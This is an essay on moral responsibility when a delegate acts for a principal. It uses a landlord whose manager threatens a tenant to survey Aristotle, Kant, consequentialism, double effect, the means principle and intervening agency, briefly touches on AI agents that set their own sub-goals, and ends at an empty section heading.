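# Moral responsibility when others act on our behalf: delegation and the moral weight of means

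## What it means to act through someone else

People get much of what they want by having someone or something else act for them. A patient has a surgeon operate, a board has a chief executive run the company, a parent has a school teach the children, and more and more people have software write a program or book a trip. Each case has a principal, the person or body that sets an end and has another pursue it, and a delegate, the person or machine that acts for the principal. Lawyers and economists usually call the delegate an "agent", but philosophers use that word for anyone who acts and engineers use it for a kind of software, so "delegate" is less ambiguous. The end is the purpose of the action, and the means are whatever the delegate does to achieve it, including what the delegate does to other people.

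Delegation involves some ignorance of the means. A patient, for example, needs a surgeon partly because the patient doesn't know how to direct the operation. So it would be odd to require principals always to know their delegates' methods. The difficulty starts when a delegate achieves the principal's goal by doing something to a third person that the principal should not have done personally.

The owner of a flat wants it empty by March so that she can sell it, but the tenant does not want to leave. She hires a manager, who threatens the tenant, and the tenant leaves in February, badly frightened. We can imagine three versions of this case that differ only in how the owner dealt with the manager. In the first, she ordered the threats. In the second, she said "whatever it takes" and hung up. In the third, she asked him to use lawful means and never checked whether he did. The tenant suffers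 the same thing and the owner gets the same empty flat in each version, yet it is hard to believe that the three owners are morally equivalent.

The manager has not let the owner down. Writers on delegation often worry about the "principal-agent problem", which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes as the case of a delegate whose motives do not match the principal's, and who may put their own motives first or hold back information. A manager who pocketed the fee and did nothing would fit that description, but one who makes threats may be perfectly loyal. Greater loyalty might only have led to harsher threats, and the harm falls on someone who was not party to the arrangement.

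Tomašev and colleagues also list ways that acts of delegation can differ, including how much freedom the delegate has in pursuing sub-tasks and how closely the principal monitors the work. The owner who orders threats leaves the manager almost no freedom over the part that matters, while the owner who says "whatever it takes" leaves him complete freedom over it. The owner who asks for lawful means sets a limit, but she doesn't monitor the manager, so the limit holds only as far as he chooses to respect it.

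### Aristotle on deliberation

The idea that ends and means call for different kinds of thinking goes back at least to Aristotle, who claims in *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends but about means". A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. They assume the end and work backwards, asking what would bring it about, and what would bring that about, until they reach something they can do. Aristotle compares this to analysing a construction in geometry, where the last step found is the first one to carry out. If several means would work, the person looks for the easiest and best. If a necessary step turns out to be impossible, for example because it requires money that nobody will supply, the person gives up.

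The owner's reasoning fits this pattern well. To sell in the spring she needs the flat empty, so the tenant must go, and someone must deal with the tenant. She can call her manager, and her planning stops there. Aristotle counts what our friends can bring about as, "in a sense", possible through our own efforts, because the moving principle is in ourselves. This is a passing remark about friends, not a theory of delegation, but it makes it harder for the owner to say that the manager's conduct had nothing to do with her. If his efforts counted as within her power while she was planning, she needs to explain why they stopped counting once the tenant complained. She may be able to, since the manager is an adult who made his own decision.

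Aristotle also ties means to character. On his account, we wish for ends and choose means, and our choices show our character better than our actions do. A gentle owner and a brutal one can both wish for an empty flat, but they would choose different ways to empty it. A principal who leaves the means to someone else therefore gives up many of the choices that would have shown her character, though her choice of manager and the wording of her instructions still show some of it.

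The philosopher Agnes Callard reads Aristotle as treating the choice of means as an ethical matter, although a quick reading might suggest that it is only a matter of technique. She takes his comparison with geometry seriously. Someone constructing a square inside a circle must follow the rules of construction, or the result is only a drawing that looks like a square. Similarly, on Callard's reading, a person deliberating about health or wealth aims to get it in a way that keeps it a genuine good. The end stays fixed, as it does for Hume, but the means can spoil it. An empty flat that the owner got by terrifying someone would then resemble the drawing, and "best" in Aristotle's "easiest and best" would mean more than "most efficient".

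### Why the line between ends and means moves

An obvious objection to Aristotle's claim is that people do deliberate about ends. A doctor can lie awake wondering whether to go on treating a dying patient, or whether to go on being a doctor. The claim is more plausible if it applies to one stretch of deliberation at a time. A person has to hold something fixed while working out the rest, but may question that same thing next week. Aristotle himself opens the work with ends that serve other ends. Bridle-making serves riding, and riding serves strategy, whose end is victory, so the good bridle that is the bridle-maker's end is also a means for the cavalry.

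In the flat example, too, one person's means is another's end. The manager's end is to get the flat vacated. For the owner, that is a means to a sale, which may itself be a means to paying off a debt. If the manager decides to frighten the tenant and pays a man to hammer on the door at night, frightening the tenant is the manager's means and the hired man's end. Each person in the chain can truthfully say "I only decided how to do what I had to do", but each has also set a goal for the next.

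So a principal who hands over the means usually hands over some lesser ends with them. This also happens when the principal leaves the end vague. In the dissertation *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), Richardson points out that it often helps to make an end more concrete before trying to act on it, and argues that people can do this rationally, along with reconciling one end with another. "Empty by March" leaves open whether the owner means the first of March or the thirty-first, whether she would accept a later date if the tenant would then leave willingly, and how much she would pay to avoid a quarrel. If she has not answered these questions, the manager must, and his answers settle how much the tenant's peace of mind counts against two weeks' delay. That is a judgement about what is worth having, and an owner who says "whatever it takes" leaves it to him too, perhaps without noticing.

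The distinction between ends and means is clear enough when applied to a particular act of delegation. The end is what the principal asked the delegate to achieve, and the means are everything the delegate then did to achieve it. An owner could still redescribe her end as "the flat lawfully empty", which turns a limit on the means into part of the goal. But whether she counts "lawfully" as part of the end or the means matters much less than whether she told the manager to act lawfully and meant it.

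### Handing over to machines

Machines can take over more or less of this, and the philosopher De Mul (2010) distinguishes three stages in *Moral Machines*. In the first, designers build moral values and norms into an artefact. Verbeek (2016) gives an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour, in which designers who want to prevent speeding delegate that task to a speed bump. The designers choose both the goal and the means before they lay the bump. In the second stage, people delegate moral means to a machine, and in the third they delegate both the means and the goals.

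In the case of the flat, the first stage might be a letting program with a norm built into it, such as never sending a notice to quit before the legal period has run. At the second stage, a program told "empty by March" would choose the letters, the offers and the timing, and so take over the means. At the third, a program told only to look after the owner's properties would conclude that this flat ought to be empty, and so take over a goal as well. De Mul argues that outsourcing of this kind can enhance people's moral autonomy as well as undermine it.

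An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses at least some of the steps itself. Chai and Railton write in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) that people still set most of the goals, while the software forms the sub-goals and carries out the plans. As of late 2026, such systems write programs, drive taxis and make financial trades, and an agent with a large job may pass parts of it to other agents.

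That puts most AI agents at de Mul's middle stage, but the boundary with the last stage is a matter of degree, because sub-goals are themselves goals. It is therefore useful to ask how large a goal a given system settled without anyone checking. Chai and Railton's explanation of why people accept this would also apply to human delegates: a user often cannot spell out every step in advance, and nobody would take a driverless taxi that needed instructions for each turn.

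None of this depends on whether the software has a mind. *Delegation* (Remmelt, 2020) quotes a definition from a report on AI safety that treats humans as "the primary seat of agency" so that the argument need not depend on AI systems having a perspective of their own. A person can delegate to a thing that understands nothing, as the speed bump shows. Whether such a thing can share the blame is a separate question.

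### Cause, accountability and liability

"Responsible" has several meanings, and arguments about delegation often confuse them. In one sense, the manager is responsible for the flat because dealing with it is his job. Tomašev and colleagues define intelligent delegation so that it includes a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. The authority and the task clearly can pass from owner to manager, and the owner is then free of the task. Blame need not pass in the same way, because the manager can become blameworthy without the owner becoming any less so.

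A person is causally responsible for an outcome if they helped bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this from moral responsibility with two examples. A young child can cause an outcome without the capacities that moral responsibility requires. An adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but may not be to blame if there was no reason to expect it. All three owners are causally responsible for the tenant's fright, since without their calls the manager would have stayed at home. The locksmith who changed the lock, believing that the tenant had moved out, is also causally responsible in a small way.

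A person is accountable for an act or outcome when it is fitting to blame them for it or to demand repair from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility share at least three conditions: a causal connection with some control over the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences and the ability to consider them, and freedom to choose. The owner who ordered threats meets all three. For the other two owners, the argument is mostly about knowledge. "Whatever it takes" does not mention threats, but almost any owner would see that it allows them. The owner who asked for lawful means also did not know about the threats, but could have found out by making one more call.

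Aristotle says that people who act through ignorance of the particular circumstances act involuntarily only if they are pained by it afterwards. So an owner who is horrified to learn about the threats differs from one who shrugs, even though they knew equally little in February.

Some philosophers distinguish accountability from attributability, a more basic kind of moral assessment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Gary Watson with the distinction. Behaviour is attributable to people when it shows what they value. Holding them accountable also involves making demands of them and treating them adversely when they fall short, which raises questions of fairness. Suppose the manager who heard "whatever it takes" happened to be a decent man who found the tenant a better flat. There would be no victim and nothing to repair, but the owner's words would still show how little she cared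 about the tenant. Attributionists think this sort of attributability is enough for accountability, but other philosophers disagree.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or to accept punishment, and it can exist without blame. Many legal systems make employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. Conversely, an owner who took care to hint at a wrong without ordering it may deserve a great deal of blame even though no court could hold her liable. Philosophers also worry that a machine may cause harm that warrants blame when no one can fittingly be blamed, a situation they call a responsibility gap.

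### What is in dispute

The example of the flat raises three questions. One is whether the means matter apart from the results. Everybody can agree that threats are bad insofar as they frighten the tenant, because the fright is itself a result. People disagree about whether there are also means constraints, moral limits that hold even when breaking them would give a better result. Are the threats still wrong if the owner needs the money for her child's operation and the tenant will have forgotten them by summer?

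Another question is whether the principal is responsible for the means. A person could be certain that the threats were wrong and still blame only the manager, who could have refused. Someone who rejects means constraints altogether could hold the owner accountable for the fear the threats caused, as for any other bad result she helped produce and could have foreseen.

A principal who does not attend to the means may lose something even if nobody does anything wrong. Suppose the manager is scrupulous, the tenant leaves satisfied, and the owner neither knows nor wonders how it happened. No one has a complaint against her, but if Aristotle is right about where character shows, she has missed a chance to exercise hers. That may be a real loss, or it may be a sensible way to save her attention for things that matter more.

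Experiments and laws are relevant to these questions but don't settle them. Sripada (2025), in *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, treats responsibility as a question of when it would be appropriate to praise or blame someone, while an experiment records when people actually do. Suppose a study finds that people blame the owner less if a manager makes the threats than if she makes them herself. She may be less blameworthy, or hiring a manager may be an effective way to dodge blame she deserves, and the finding is consistent with both. Experiments can refute factual premises, such as the claim that people behave just as well through others as in person, which someone might use to defend delegation. Law is useful because judges have had to draw lines in many real disputes between owners, managers and tenants. But they also have to get victims compensated, deter future offenders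 and work with whatever evidence the parties can produce. A court that makes the owner compensate the tenant has decided who bears the loss, possibly without asking whether she deserves any blame.

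## Arguments over whether means matter apart from results

Ripstein (2024) observes in *Means and Ends* that most criminals are after money, which is a lawful thing to want, and that criminal courts inquire into how they tried to get it. Most people would probably judge the owner of the flat in the same way, objecting to the threats but not to her wish to sell in the spring. Ripstein adds that critics often call this attention to means superficial and suspect that a concern with ends lies behind it. They might argue that we forbid threats only because life would be worse for everybody if landlords made them.

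Consequentialists would side with the critics. They hold that whether an act is right depends only on how good or bad its consequences are, so a means counts for or against an act only through its effects. Besides the tenant's fear, they would count his neighbours' alarm and the manager's greater readiness to do the same again. Once they had counted all these effects, they would give no further weight to the fact that the act was a threat.

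A consequentialist also does not care whether someone produces a result in person. *The Mere Means Objection*, an essay from an online guide to utilitarianism (the best-known consequentialist theory), describes a choice between giving medicine to two children and giving it to a pharmacist, who could then save three other children. A utilitarian helps the pharmacist, because four people then survive instead of two, and it does not matter who hands the three children their medicine. The philosopher Frances Kamm objects that choosing this way means deciding against people because they are not useful for saving others, and so treating people "merely as means".

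### Dewey's reply to Trotsky

In 1937 the philosopher John Dewey headed a commission that examined the charges against Leon Trotsky in the Moscow trials and cleared him. Trotsky published his essay *Their Morals and Ours* in the first half of 1938, and Dewey criticised it in the same magazine that August. According to Novack (1965), Trotsky wanted to reply, but other work prevented him.

The exchange between Trotsky and Dewey is useful because they agreed about so much. Trotsky wrote that only its end can justify a means, and that the end must itself be justified. His final end was to increase human power over nature and abolish the power of people over one another. He denied that this made every means permissible, and allowed only what "really" leads to the liberation of mankind. Dewey (1938), in *On Their Morals and Ours*, accepted that only consequences can justify a means. But he objected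 that people use the word "end" both for the consequences an action actually reaches and for what he called the end-in-view, the idea of those consequences that someone has while deciding. For example, a man's idea of the house he wants to build is separate from the finished house, and he uses it to direct the building. Dewey thought that "the end justifies the means" had a bad reputation because people let the end-in-view justify their methods and then saw no need to examine what those methods would actually bring about.

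On Dewey's reading, Trotsky made a sophisticated version of this mistake. He deduced from a supposed law of history that class struggle was the means to liberation. Dewey compared him to a biologist who deduces the only route to health from a law of biology and sees no further need to study living things. Even a true law of history would not establish that class struggle leads to liberation, and it would not help anyone choose among the many ways of conducting the struggle. New Politics' *Revisiting Their Morals and Ours* concludes that Dewey's main objection was to this a priori choice of class struggle, not to Trotsky's view of means and ends as such. The two are hard to separate, though, because Dewey objected to the a priori choice on the grounds that it excused one means from having its consequences examined.

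"Empty by March" is an end-in-view, the one consequence the owner has in mind. When she hears in February that the flat is empty, she learns that this consequence has come about. The tenant's fright is just as much a consequence. On Dewey's account, an end justifies the means only if all their consequences are counted, so she cannot say that the sale justified the manager's methods until she has found out what they were and counted their effects. A consequentialist therefore has good reason to take an interest in means.

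Mohandas Gandhi and Aldous Huxley went further than Dewey and argued that the means shape the end itself. In *Hind Swaraj* (1909), Gandhi compared the means to a seed and the end to the tree that grows from it. He also gave the example of a man who wants another man's watch. The watch becomes stolen property if he fights for it, a purchase if he pays for it, and a gift if he pleads for it. In *Ends and Means* (1937), Huxley argued that people who use violence to reach a just and peaceful society will not reach one, because their methods determine what sort of society they get.

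Huxley predicts that violent movements will acquire violent habits and leaders, and that their victims will remember. A consequentialist can accept this and count these effects among the consequences. But the prediction sometimes fails: a frightened tenant may tell nobody, and the buyer may live happily in the flat for thirty years. Gandhi's example of the watch suggests a different claim, close to Callard's reading of Aristotle, that a man who steals a watch has not obtained the same thing as a man who receives it as a present. This claim depends on what the person wanted, not on whether anyone resents the means. If the owner wanted only vacant possession, the threats got her exactly that, and anyone objecting on these grounds would still have to argue that she should have wanted more.

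### An example with numbers

Suppose the empty flat is worth 10 units to the owner. The manager can offer the tenant money to leave early, which has a 0.6 chance of working, or falsely tell him that the council has condemned the building, which has a 0.9 chance. The lie causes the tenant some worry and wasted trouble whether or not he leaves. For simplicity, assume that the offer harms nobody and that both options cost the owner the same.

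| Harm from the lie | Value of the honest route | Value of the deceitful route | A principal who looks only at success | A consequentialist | A strict constraint theorist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 | chooses deceit | chooses honesty | chooses honesty |
| 2 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | chooses deceit | chooses deceit | chooses honesty |

When the harm is 4, the consequentialist and the constraint theorist both prefer honesty, and both object to a principal who compares managers by how often they get flats empty. That principal would choose deceit even if the harm were 40. When the harm is 2, the consequentialist favours the lie, but the constraint theorist still refuses. The consequentialist's preference switches at a harm of 3, the value of the extra 0.3 chance of success.

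A consequentialist who dislikes the second result can ask whether 2 is the total harm. Tenants may tell others about the lie, and a manager who lies to tenants may also lie to owners. If these further harms total more than 1 unit, honesty again has the better outcome. This reply is often sensible for real lies, but it makes the second case like the first, and a critic can lower the tenant's harm until deceit again has the better outcome with every harm counted. The dispute about means constraints is about cases of this kind.

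Whether the owner has even *some* reason to lie is open to dispute. The argument that she does is that she has a reason to want the flat empty and lying would help. This relies on the liberal transmission principle, the idea that if people have a reason to do something, they have a reason to take any means to it. In *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, Kiesewetter and Gertken argue that there are good reasons to reject this principle. If they are right, the fact that a method would work does not always count even slightly in its favour.

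### Kant on using people merely as a means

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known means constraint in his Formula of Humanity, which requires everyone to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and "never merely as a means". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* points out that people use one another all the time without doing anything wrong, as when diners use waiters to get a meal and waiters use diners to get tips. What the constraint forbids therefore depends heavily on the meaning of "merely". Kant's own example of a violation is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he will not keep. Kant wrote that the lender cannot possibly agree to being treated this way.

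Philosophers disagree about what sort of agreement Kant meant. Derek Parfit took it to be agreement that would be rational, whether or not the person ever gives it. But a heavy man could rationally agree to be pushed in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, so on this reading the pusher does not use him merely as a means. Christine Korsgaard asked instead whether the act leaves the other person any possibility of agreeing. A lie does not, because nobody can agree to a trick he doesn't know about. But a surgeon who kills a healthy man for his organs might pass this test, since the man could in principle have volunteered. Requiring actual consent rules out the surgeon's act, but it also seems to count against a stranger who restarts the heart of a collapsed jogger, since she cannot consent.

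Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, reads Kant as setting a condition on the reasoning of the person who acts. Someone uses another person merely as a means if he uses her for his ends without making that use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on her genuine consent. The jogger case poses no problem for this account, because the stranger isn't using her for anything. Kleingeld also imagines a genocidal dictator who selects prisoners for dangerous medical experiments. One prisoner, a radical utilitarian, consents. The dictator laughs at his consent and would have gone ahead without it, so on Kleingeld's account she uses him merely as a means, as she does the other prisoners.

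Some problems remain for the constraint against using people merely as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a doctor who enrols an unconscious patient in a trial because only the experimental treatment could save him. She seems to use him for the study without his consent, but few people would say that she wrongs him. Someone who steps into a stranger's shadow to get the light out of her eyes also uses him without asking. Kant allowed no exceptions, whereas many people think it would be permissible to use one person to save a million from a nuclear attack. Philosophers who agree with them often weaken the constraint, so that there is always a strong reason against using someone merely as a means but other reasons can outweigh it.

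The manager's lie about the condemned building would do the tenant no harm if he moved somewhere nicer and never learned the truth. A consequentialist would then have no harm to count against the lie, but a Kantian would say that the manager had still wronged him.

### Double effect

Another tradition focuses on the role harm plays in a person's plan. The doctrine of double effect goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may kill an attacker if he intends to save his own life and not to kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that the traditional doctrine permits an act with a good and a bad effect if the act itself is good or neutral, the person does not intend the bad effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is important enough to compensate for the harm. Plausible versions also require the person to minimize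 the harm, and Michael Walzer argues that this can mean accepting some extra risk or giving up some benefit.

The usual example of the doctrine of double effect is a pair of bomber pilots. One bombs civilians to break the enemy's will, and the other bombs a military target, foreseeing that the same number of civilians will die. Similarly, suppose a landlord renovates the flat upstairs, knowing that the drilling will make her tenant miserable and perhaps that he will leave because of it. Another landlord has a man drill at the same hours only to make the tenant miserable enough to leave. The tenant hears the same noise in both cases, but under the doctrine the first landlord may be acting permissibly if the work is worth doing and she keeps the noise down where she can. The second is using the tenant's misery as a means to get him out.

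Opponents reply that people can describe their intentions too conveniently. The manager might say that he never intended the tenant to be afraid, because he needed the tenant only to believe that staying was dangerous, and that he regretted the fear that came with the belief. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to what a person intends that calling them side effects seems like cheating, but it is hard to say how close a harm must be to count as intended. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that if people intend only what they need for their purposes, the traditional doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive".

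Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to avoid this problem by asking whether the person intended to *involve* the victim. In what Quinn called direct agency, someone harms people by deliberately involving them in something to further his purpose through their involvement. The harm itself need not be useful to him. So it doesn't matter whether the manager wanted the tenant's fear or only the tenant's belief, since he meant to influence the tenant either way. Quinn thought such choices need a larger benefit to justify them than the same harm would need as a side effect, because they carry an offensive presumption that the victim is available for one's purposes. He did not think they were always wrong.

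Some direct agency seems permissible, which is a difficulty for Quinn. A surgeon, for example, involves her patient in an operation that may kill him. This does not defeat Quinn's view, since he never claimed that direct agency was always wrong, and the patient has normally agreed. Reibetanz (1998) raises a more troubling objection in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*. People can do apparently permissible things for the very reasons that Quinn found objectionable. If those reasons make an act wrong, they make these acts wrong too, including some that double effect was supposed to allow.

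### The means principle

Victor Tadros puts the constraint more simply in *The Ends of Harm* (2011). People may sometimes pursue a good even if this causes a lesser harm to others as a side effect, but they may not pursue it by using others as a means. In *Wrongdoing Without Motives*, Walen (2013) explains the two main exceptions. It may be permissible to use someone who freely consents, or to use someone to enforce a duty he owes. Tadros needs the second exception because he wants to justify punishing offenders to deter crime. The same exception matters for landlords. An owner who has bailiffs remove a tenant who refuses to leave after his lease has ended is enforcing a duty, but he would not be enforcing one if he had the tenant removed in the middle of the lease.

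Tadros describes the principle as a multiplier on the harm done to someone used as a mere means, so it is not absolute. He would allow a person to kill one that way to save a million. If the multiplier in the earlier example is 2, a figure chosen only for illustration, a lie that does 2 units of harm counts as doing 4, and honesty scores higher, 6 to 5. If the lie does only 1 unit of harm, it counts as doing 2, and deceit scores higher, 7 to 6. This moderate constraint theorist switches at a harm of 1.5, while the consequentialist switches at 3. He still has to weigh the harm against the benefit, so deceit can be justified if the owner has enough at stake.

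Kamm, Quinn and Thomas Nagel appeal to people's moral status to explain why the way a harm comes about should make it count for more. According to *The Scope of the Means Principle*, they argue that we care about what others are permitted to do to us as well as what they actually do. A tenant whom nobody may terrorise for the general good has a standing that he would lack if terrorising him were permitted whenever the benefits were large enough. Kamm nevertheless argues, in an essay on assisted dying, that doctors may sometimes intentionally end a life. The appeal to status will not persuade many consequentialists, who will point out that respecting one person's status can leave five others dead. But it explains why someone might accept a consequentialist's estimate of every harm and benefit and still reject the conclusion.

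Philosophers who accept the means principle still have to say when one person uses another. Jonathan Quong proposes asking whether the act could have succeeded if the victim and the victim's rightful property had been absent, regardless of what anyone intended. Suppose a trolley is about to kill five people and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. She does not use him, because she would save the five just as well if the side track were empty. But someone who saves the five by toppling a heavy man into the trolley's path uses him, because the rescue could not succeed without him.

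Extending the means principle to property has odd results. *The Scope of the Means Principle* describes a trolley heading for fifteen people. A bystander can divert it towards Barry by using his wrench, which is lying nearby, or towards three other people by using a branch that nobody owns. On Quong's principle she may not use the wrench, so she may save the fifteen only by killing the three. It is hard to believe that owning the wrench could protect Barry when three others would die instead.

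### Whether intentions can make an act wrong

The doctrine of double effect and Tadros's version of the means principle make the permissibility of an act depend partly on what the person intends. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought this absurd. A bystander at the switch might hate the man on the side track and ask whether she may turn the trolley. It would be very strange to answer that she may if she intends to save the five but not if she intends to kill the one. The trolley does the same thing either way, and she is asking whether to pull the lever rather than asking about her character.

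Tadros himself raises a related difficulty. Suppose the hateful bystander is good with switches and a kindly one is clumsy. If motives determined what was permissible, the kindly bystander should push her aside and try the switch himself, at some risk to the five. Anyone choosing a delegate faces a less extreme version of this choice, and hiring the nicer of two surgeons instead of the better one would often be self-indulgent.

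Scanlon, in *Intention and Permissibility*, tries to explain why intention seems to matter to whether an act is permissible when, in many cases, it does not. People use moral principles both to decide what to do and to appraise afterwards how someone decided. A person's intention can show that they reasoned badly even when the act was permissible. Scanlon thinks that the pilot who bombs civilians to break the enemy's will acts wrongly because demoralising people by killing their neighbours is not the sort of military gain that could justify the deaths, and we can see that without knowing the pilot's intention.

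Defenders of double effect have several replies. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, says that critics have misunderstood the doctrine, and distinguishes a type of act from a particular instance of it. Roughly, the question is whether someone could do this kind of thing with an acceptable intention, whatever this particular bystander feels. Tadros likewise describes a permissible act as one that is an option for a properly motivated person, but also thinks that the hateful bystander's intention is a wrong-making feature of what she does. Walen objects that this seems to put her on a level with a murderer, even though she knowingly saved five people and caused a justifiable death. Walen says she deserves blame for her reasons but has done no great wrong.

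The better reply is to find cases where people behave identically but their intentions still seem to affect whether they act permissibly. In one of Tadros's cases, two people separately add poison to a victim's water pipe. Either dose alone would kill him slowly and painfully, but together they kill him quickly. The first poisoner wants him dead. The second cannot stop the first or warn the victim, and adds her dose only to spare him pain. It is at least plausible that she acts permissibly, and that she would not if she added the same dose to get his money.

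*The Scope of the Means Principle* describes a case in which Billy is sliding on ice into the path of a trolley that will paralyse him. Sarah could grab him, but she would lose an arm. Nobody is required to make that sacrifice, so she does nothing wrong if she holds back to save her arm. Now suppose she is willing to lose the arm and is already reaching out when she sees five people further down the track and realises that Billy's body would slow the trolley. She pulls back her hand so that the trolley will hit him. Many readers will feel that this is wrong, though an onlooker would see the same thing in both versions.

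Walen does not think such cases save Tadros's view. In *Transcending the Means Principle*, Walen (2014) tries to account for most of the same verdicts without appealing to anyone's reasons. The man on the side track has a claim not to be hit, but honouring it would leave the five worse off than if that man had never been there. Honouring the heavy man's claim would not, since the five would have died without him anyway. Walen argues that the first kind of claim is much weaker. Alexander, in *The Means Principle*, also applies the constraint to the causal means people use, and treats their mental states as relevant to how culpable they are.

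Walen has a further explanation of the poisoners case, which is the most useful idea here for thinking about delegation. He faults the first poisoner because she was prepared to poison the victim whether or not it helped him, while the second was not. Walen therefore separates acting for a bad reason, which is often permissible, from acting on an intention that would lead a person to do something impermissible if circumstances called for it. He calls the range of acts that an intention might lead to its scope, and holds that people should keep impermissible acts out of it. A real plan includes different actions for different circumstances, and a person can be at fault for what she planned to do in circumstances that never arise.

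### What a principal intends when she leaves the means open

These writers mostly have in mind someone who chooses her own means, but the owner who said "whatever it takes" and hung up did not choose any, which leaves open the question of what she intended.

The owner intended the manager to use some means of getting the tenant out, and she left the choice of means to him. She might say that she intended only an empty flat and that the threats were a side effect of hiring him, but this is too generous to her, because the threats were the means he chose. Her plan depended on his doing something to get the tenant out, whereas the military pilot's plan would work just as well if no civilians lived near the target. Even if the threats were a side effect, she would have trouble with the requirement to keep foreseen harm small, because she could easily have added the word "lawfully" to her instructions.

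Someone who delegates a choice does not always intend whatever the other person picks, so the manager's choice of threats does not by itself show that the owner intended threats. Someone who asks a chef to surprise her does not intend to eat walnuts just because the chef uses them, especially if she is allergic. In a similar example from Kleingeld, a woman at a music festival sits down in the dark on what she thinks is a large bag but is actually a man in a drunken coma. She does not use him as a means in Kant's sense, because he plays no part in her reasoning. Similarly, an owner who believed her manager was scrupulous and told him to "do it your usual way" would not have intended threats, even if he turned out to make them regularly.

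The remaining possibility is that she intended any means that worked, including threats. This fits the phrase "whatever it takes" best, and Walen's idea of scope makes sense of it. Her plan allowed for the manager threatening the tenant, and she was content for him to do so. That would be true even if he had found the tenant a better flat instead. Walen was writing about what a person's intention would lead that person to do, so applying the idea to the owner requires assuming that the manager's acts can fall within the scope of her plan. That assumption seems fair when she has told him, in effect, that he need not check with her, though whether she is also responsible for his choice is a separate question.

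How bad it is to accept harmful means depends partly on how likely they are to be used. Walen discusses a customer who orders coffee, prepared to shoot the barista if she refuses to serve him. She serves him, and no one is hurt. Walen thinks the customer has acted impermissibly but is not very culpable, because he did not expect to shoot anyone. By the same reasoning, it is worse to say "whatever it takes" to a man with a history of frightening tenants than to a letting agent too timid to frighten anyone.

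It also matters whether she meant "whatever it takes" literally, since people say it to plumbers without meaning to authorize threats. She hung up before the manager could ask, "Should I threaten him?" If she would have answered "Good God, no", her intention did not include threats, and her fault was careless wording. If she would have answered "I don't want to know", it did include them.

On Kleingeld's reading of Kant, the owner who didn't want to know is at fault even if the tenant ends up happy, because she did not make her plan conditional on his agreement. If he did agree, that would be luck, as with the volunteer in the dictator's experiment. This assumes that she was using the tenant, which is not obvious. Under Quong's test, if we take the tenant away, her plan still succeeds because the flat is already empty. The tenant seems less like the heavy man than like a spectator whom an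 usher shoves aside to reach a child slipping through a balcony railing, and some philosophers deny that the usher uses the spectator. Quinn also thought it less bad to harm someone who is in the way than to harm someone in order to exploit him. However, the manager did rely on the tenant's fear to get him to pack. And if the lease ran past March, the tenant had a rightful claim to the flat, so Quong's principle applies if clearing the flat early counts as using it.

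Quong's test gives the same verdict on the threats whichever owner hired the manager. To distinguish between the owners, we have to ask what they intended or what risks they took.

The owner who asked for lawful means and never checked had a narrower intention. If she was sincere, she did not intend threats as a means, so she is not at fault for intending them under either double effect or Tadros's principle. She may still have been careless. On Walen's view, people who fail to keep impermissible acts out of their plans are excused only if they were not reckless or negligent about it. Walzer's requirement to accept some burden to reduce foreseen harm also applies to her if she had any inkling of what might happen. If she had heard that the manager's last two tenants left in tears, she could reasonably have been expected to make one more phone call. It is hard to see how she violated any of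 these principles if she had heard only good things about him.

Her instruction to keep to the law also left a gap, because a manager can legally make a tenant wretched by scheduling inspections at the least convenient hour the lease allows and starting building work as early as the rules permit. If she would have been content with that, it was within the scope of what she intended.

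## Arguments over responsibility for what a delegate does

The owner can agree that the threats were wrong but reply that she did not make them. The manager is an adult who could have refused, or found the tenant a better flat. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré made the legal version of this argument in *Causation in the Law*, where they wrote that the "free, deliberate and informed intervention of a second person" who intends the harm, or recklessly risks it, normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. On this view, the manager is an intervening agent, a person whose free choice comes between the owner's act and the harm.

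Their principle applies only if the second person is "not acting in concert with the first", so it is less useful to principals than it looks. An owner who orders her manager to make threats is acting in concert with him, so she cannot appeal to it. The owner who said "whatever it takes" was acting in concert with the manager to clear the flat, and could argue only that she was not acting in concert with him in the methods he used. The principle best fits the owner who asked for lawful means, because the manager did what she had told him not to do.

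It is also unclear why a free choice should have this effect. The criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish traced the idea to "an ingrained view of the world" in which how an act leads to harm is central to blame, so that risking a landslide differs from risking that somebody will commit a crime. He admitted that the source of this view was "a bit mysterious". In *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, Bazargan-Forward (2016) calls it "an intuition in search of a foundation", a phrase borrowed from Samuel Scheffler.

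Bernard Williams suggested a possible foundation in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). Jim, a traveller in South America, meets a captain who is about to have twenty villagers shot. The captain offers to free the others if Jim, as his guest, shoots one of them himself. If Jim refuses, all twenty die. Williams thought that Jim should probably accept, but objected to how easily utilitarians reach that answer. They hold Jim as responsible for deaths he fails to prevent as for a death he causes. Williams replied that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that describing the captain's killings as something Jim brings about by refusing ignores the captain's own intentions and projects.

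This helps the owner less than it helps Jim. The captain already meant to shoot the villagers when Jim arrived, but the manager had no quarrel with the tenant until the owner rang him, and he was carrying out her project. She also acted herself by making the call. The legal philosopher John Gardner wrote that "my actions include my actions of contributing to your actions". Someone can therefore accept Williams's claim about special responsibility and still hold the owner responsible for setting the manager to work. The remaining dispute is whether she is also to blame for the threats, and how much.

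### The Symmetry Argument

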